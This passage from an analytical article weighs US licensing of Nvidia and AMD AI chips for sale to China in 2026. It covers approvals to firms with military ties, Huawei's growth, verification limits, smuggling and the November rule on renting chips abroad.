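BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for the search company Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of Chinese military companies. Together they account for 272,000 chips, or 31 percent of the total.

McGuire called it "astonishing" that more than 30 percent of the chips "sent to China" had gone to such companies, and he questioned whether Commerce had done any serious security review. His percentage is right, but it refers to approvals, not deliveries. The Pentagon added some of the buyers to its list only after BIS had cleared their licences, according to Inquisitr, citing Bloomberg Law, so BIS could not have ignored those designations. The timing probably does little to excuse the approval for Tencent, the largest of the four buyers, which Khawam described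 in early March as already designated.

BIS replied that several agencies had taken part in its decisions and that the January rule sets "significant additional national security-related requirements". Nvidia said that the reviews had taken more than half a year and that the approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes". Neither BIS nor Nvidia explained in its reply why the conditions were good enough for a company that the Pentagon links to China's military.

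Mast called Maginfra and New Matrix, two other names in Nvidia's applications, "fake companies" and suspected them of being fronts for smuggling. *The New York Times* had found that both had empty offices and connections to companies under national security sanctions. Mast said he would be very concerned "if BIS approved" sales to them, so he had evidently not established that it did. According to the committee, Nvidia and AMD had rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application, so the ratings were little help to a licensing officer in distinguishing Tencent from a company with an empty office.

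The records therefore give some support to Mast's complaint that American chips were going to companies with military ties, but they contain no evidence of what any buyer did with the chips.

### Would 900,000 chips make a difference?

Khawam estimated that the January rule allowed nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, about twice expected Chinese production in 2026. That implies Chinese factories would make the equivalent of about 450,000 H200s. By May, BIS had approved almost as many chips as the estimated ceiling. The approved total was a little higher in H200-equivalents, because an MI325X is about a third more powerful than an H200. The ceiling rises as American sales continue, so BIS had not necessarily reached it.

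If all the approved chips had arrived, China's supply of new AI computing power for the year would have roughly tripled. The chips reportedly waiting in Hong Kong alone would more than double it. The 3.4 million chips that Nvidia and AMD requested would have been more than seven times China's expected production, and more than the three million McGuire used in his warning about H200 exports.

Khawam writes that 900,000 of these chips could train models as good as or better than the best American ones. In 8-bit calculations, they would match the performance of about 360,000 top Blackwell chips.

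Some Chinese developers describe computing power as their main limitation. Alibaba's top AI scientist said in January that there was at most a 20 percent chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years, and he mainly blamed the shortage of computing power. Alibaba wanted to buy American chips, so he had some reason to stress the shortage. But the admission was unflattering to Alibaba, and other Chinese scientists have made similar ones.

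Rasgon disagreed about the scale, calling H200 shipments to China "a rounding error" compared with the size of the market. He and Khawam can both be right. A few hundred thousand older chips are a small addition to the world's supply, but they could be enough for two or three Chinese developers to train a leading model if those developers got most of them.

Selling China 900,000 H200s would not come close to giving it more computing power than the United States. But Mast was worried about military uses, and a Chinese company does not need to match all of America's data centres to build an AI system that helps pilots or hackers. The evidence on quantity favours Mast, with the large qualification that most of the chips had not been delivered.

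### What Nvidia and the US government earned

The sales earned less than their supporters had hoped. Faisal attributed the $2.4 billion to "less advanced" chips, but Kress said it came from licensed Hopper products, which are less advanced only in comparison with Blackwell. Kress said on 17 November that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" these products to China and had left them out of its forecast, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

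Customers in China and Hong Kong accounted for about 9.5 percent of Nvidia's total revenue, Inquisitr reports. That share must include much more than the $2.4 billion from licensed chips, which would be 9.5 percent of only $25 billion. Nvidia was already earning more than $50 billion in a single quarter a year earlier.

The 25 percent tariff would have brought the government at most about $600 million on that quarter's sales, and probably less, because it applies to the chips' value when they enter the United States.

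These figures weaken Nvidia's economic case against Mast's bill. Bloomberg Intelligence had put possible H200 revenue at about $10 billion a year if China accepted the chips. Nvidia's sales came close to that rate for one quarter, then fell to zero without any new law. Its business did not depend on them. But anyone who cites the low sales to dismiss Nvidia's argument must also accept that fewer chips reached China and the harm was smaller.

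The stockpile in Hong Kong is also relevant to the argument that American buyers should come first. If the report is accurate, factories in Taiwan used part of a year's capacity to make hundreds of thousands of chips that nobody was using. The exporters had to certify that this would not delay American orders, which may have been true because American customers mostly wanted newer chips. But the unused chips reflect poorly on a policy that was meant to win customers.

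### Why China held the chips back

Under President Biden, Chinese officials lobbied hard for better American chips. They changed their approach after the United States stopped and then resumed H20 sales in 2025. When Trump approved the H200 that December, the Chinese government called emergency meetings and told technology companies to pause their orders. It later gave some of them conditional approval, reportedly on the understanding that they would also buy Chinese chips.

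Khawam reports that Chinese companies expressed demand for millions of H200 chips, worth tens of billions of dollars. But the Chinese government limited the purchases, for at least two possible reasons.

One explanation for China's refusal is that it was bargaining. McGuire said early in 2026 that the refusal was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", because Chinese companies were so short of computing power that any American chips would help them. AJ Kourabi of SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, thought China was trying to build its own industry while "getting the best possible chip in the meantime". On this reading, China was holding out for Blackwell, and selling it the H200 would encourage it to ask for more.

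The other explanation is that China wanted to avoid relying on a supplier that Washington could cut off. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, told state media in January that the country would keep pursuing its own technology even if it imported Nvidia's. "The purpose of importing is to catch up better," he said. The 25 percent tariff was a further irritation because China would in effect be helping to fund the US government.

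The bargaining explanation seemed more plausible in January than it does now. By November, China had been turning away chips its companies wanted for almost a year and had not got permission to buy Blackwell chips in return. The longer it went without the chips, the more likely it seems that independence was at least part of its aim. China may still have been bargaining patiently, and the chips in Hong Kong suggest that someone expected it to relent.

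Both sides can cite China's refusal of the chips to support their case. Sacks can say that the Chinese government evidently feared the dependence on American technology that he had hoped to create. Mast can answer that this fear led China to refuse the chips, so the plan did not work. The refusal also reduced the immediate harm from the policy. If China had bought every chip on offer, Mast's problem would have been more urgent, but Sacks would have been more likely to be right about Huawei.

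Wei's remark is harder to reconcile with Sacks's argument that Chinese developers who used American chips would come to depend on them. Wei described imports as a temporary aid to a country that meant to replace them. If China could import chips while continuing to build its own industry, it would gain computing power now without giving the United States much lasting influence.

### Did the sales slow Huawei?

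Huawei grew quickly in 2026. In June, Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, reported that Huawei and a smaller Chinese rival, Cambricon, were likely to take a much larger share of the market for AI servers. *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, from Tom's Hardware, cites analysts who made the stronger forecast in its title. By the autumn, the Huawei executive Eric Xu was claiming that his company's Ascend chips already outsold Nvidia's in China, according to *Глава Huawei* (2026), from the Russian technology site ServerNews. Huawei had an obvious interest in the claim and conceded that data on Nvidia's share were hard to collect, but the claim is believable because so few H200s were getting into China.

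At its annual conference in September, Huawei also moved up the planned release of the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026). The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reported that Huawei was looking for customers in countries such as Malaysia and Egypt, although its chips still trailed Nvidia's best.

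This is roughly what Sacks had warned would happen if Nvidia left the market. He had said that selling nothing would speed up China's drive for independence, but in 2026 the drive sped up while 880,000 chips had US approval for sale. This suggests that the Chinese government, by controlling imports, had more influence over Huawei's market than the US government did. It does not refute Sacks, because the competition he wanted mostly never happened.

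Huawei admitted in September that it could not make enough chips to meet demand. It would therefore have sold just as many if some of its customers had also bought Nvidia's H200s. In the short run, American sales would mostly have added to China's computing power rather than replaced Huawei's sales.

A simple calculation shows why Mast and Sacks could disagree about who was winning the same market. It assumes that Chinese factories make the equivalent of 450,000 H200s a year, however many chips China imports. The figure of 50,000 imports is illustrative.

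| | Chinese chips | Imported chips | China's total | Chinese makers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China imports few H200s | 450,000 | 50,000 | 500,000 | 90 percent |
| China imports up to the estimated ceiling | 450,000 | 900,000 | 1,350,000 | 33 percent |

The second row is far better for the United States by Sacks's measure, market share, but far worse by Mast's, because Chinese developers have nearly three times as much computing power. Data on Huawei's sales cannot show which measure matters more.

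Sacks's case is stronger over the long term. Huawei can charge more when its customers have no alternative, and it can spend the money on new factories and software. Programmers who have to use its chips will write software for them, which makes it easier for other customers to switch to Huawei. Sales of American chips would have reduced that advantage, but it is uncertain by how much, because the Chinese government was also willing to subsidise its chipmakers and, as it showed in 2026, to keep their competitors out.

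Huawei also could not yet take over the chip market outside China. It could not make enough chips to supply its home market, so it had few to spare for countries such as Malaysia or Egypt. That could change if it solves its production problems, so the equipment controls in the MATCH Act may matter more to Huawei's future than Nvidia's sales do.

### Can the United States check how the chips are used?

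The January rule depends on promises about what happens after a chip reaches China. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that these promises faced "significant verification challenges". Khawam summarises their reasons as follows: a buyer can redirect chips once they are in China, and the most likely buyers have documented ties to the military.

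Some of the rule's conditions are easier to check than others. An American laboratory can measure a chip's speed before export, and a company can count its American sales. But if Tencent promised to keep military users off its H200s, Nvidia would have to rely on Tencent's own checks of its customers. A military research institute could rent the chips through another company, and inspecting the chips would not reveal it.

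McGuire argues that no policy can both allow chip sales to China and be enforced. The argument is strongest for large sales. The United States might be able to supervise a few thousand chips if the buyer accepted constant inspection. Supervising hundreds of thousands spread across China's largest cloud companies would be much harder. Sales small enough to supervise would also be too small to achieve Sacks's goal of taking much of the market from Huawei.

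The administration thought its conditions were strict. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress in February that Nvidia "must live with" the detailed terms of its licences. In *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff expected approvals for exporters with "the courage and wherewithal to apply". Applying takes courage because a company faces legal risk if the certifications it signs turn out to be wrong.

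That risk gives exporters a reason to be careful, but it evidently didn't deter Nvidia and AMD, which asked to sell 3.4 million chips. The risk is also small for any misuse that American investigators could not discover. The argument over safeguards is about what nobody can verify, so the lack of a proven case of misuse does little to settle it. McGuire and the two think tank researchers have the stronger argument on this point, and neither BIS nor Nvidia has explained publicly how it would detect military use inside a Chinese data centre.

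### Smuggling

China may get more computing power from unlicensed chips than from the ones BIS approved. According to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, Alice Huang reportedly helped arrange $12 billion of deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation over chips reaching China. That is five times what Nvidia earned from licensed Hopper sales in its latest quarter, although the deals probably cover a longer period and only some of the chips may have gone to China.

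Jensen Huang admitted to senators that smuggling takes place, which undercut Sacks's argument that AI computers are too big to smuggle in a suitcase. A smuggler can order them by the truckload through a front company, using ordinary paperwork and lying about who the customer is.

Supporters of legal sales could respond that smuggling is a reason to sell openly. A Chinese company that can buy H200s under licence has less need for a smuggler, and the US government learns who the buyer is. This would help only with buyers who are satisfied with H200s, since those who want Blackwell chips would still have to smuggle them or rent them abroad.

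Enforcement was weak in any case. Reuters found that some smuggling to China had gone unpunished. As of July, Commerce had not added a Chinese company to one of its main lists of restricted buyers since the previous October. Gregory Meeks complained about the gap, which was the longest in more than a decade. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he was frustrated by Commerce's delay in restricting exports to Megaspeed. His public criticism of another cabinet member's department makes it harder to accept the administration's assurance that its existing controls are enough.

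### Renting chips abroad, and the November rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could get around the ban on buying Blackwell chips by renting them. It could send its data over the internet to a data centre in Malaysia, for example, pay the centre to train a model on that data, and download the finished model. The chips stayed in Malaysia, so no one needed a licence to export them to China.

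Renting complicates both sides' arguments. The version of Mast's bill that his committee approved would not have restricted it, so Chinese developers could have been unable to buy the H200 but still able to rent better chips. For Sacks, renting offered a form of dependence that sales could not, because a data centre outside China can quickly cut off a tenant, while the United States cannot recall a chip that Tencent owns. Renting also keeps Chinese programmers on Nvidia's software.

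The administration nevertheless decided to stop it. On 16 November BIS issued a 132-page rule on sales of AI chips to foreign data centres. According to Johnson, it has three main parts:

- Data centres, chip factories and exporters must investigate who owns or controls their customers, to keep companies from countries of concern from training advanced models on American chips.
- Exports to data centres in countries under a US arms embargo face new restrictions.
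- Exporters need new licences to sell advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Lutnick found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion.

Inquisitr reports that BIS issued the rule as an "interim final" rule, without first asking for public comment, and unusually said that it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the White House National Security Council. That suggests the department responsible for export controls did not want full credit or blame for the rule.

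Four days later, Bessent rejected further limits on older chips, saying that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that remote access "has been curtailed". This is consistent with Sacks's original idea of selling China weaker chips but not the best ones, since the new rule deals with the best chips and the January rule still allows sales of the H200.

The government now does not trust a Malaysian data centre to report who is using its chips, yet it will consider letting a Chinese company run H200s in China, where American officials have much less chance of finding out who uses them. Bessent would presumably answer that the H200 is old enough for this not to matter much. Mast would say that it still matters because the chip could triple China's supply of new computing power.

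The rule supports Mast on the facts, because the administration has accepted that Chinese companies were getting important computing power through channels it did not control. It supports the other side more on who should act, because the administration issued a broad restriction within days of Huang's resignation, while Mast's bill had been before Congress for eleven months.

Bessent's claim was also premature, because companies with sales already under way have 90 days, until the middle of February 2027, to obtain the new licences. After that, the rule's effectiveness will depend on whether data centres can recognise Chinese customers that rent through front companies in other countries. Maginfra and New Matrix appeared in Nvidia's licence applications before reporters visited their offices.
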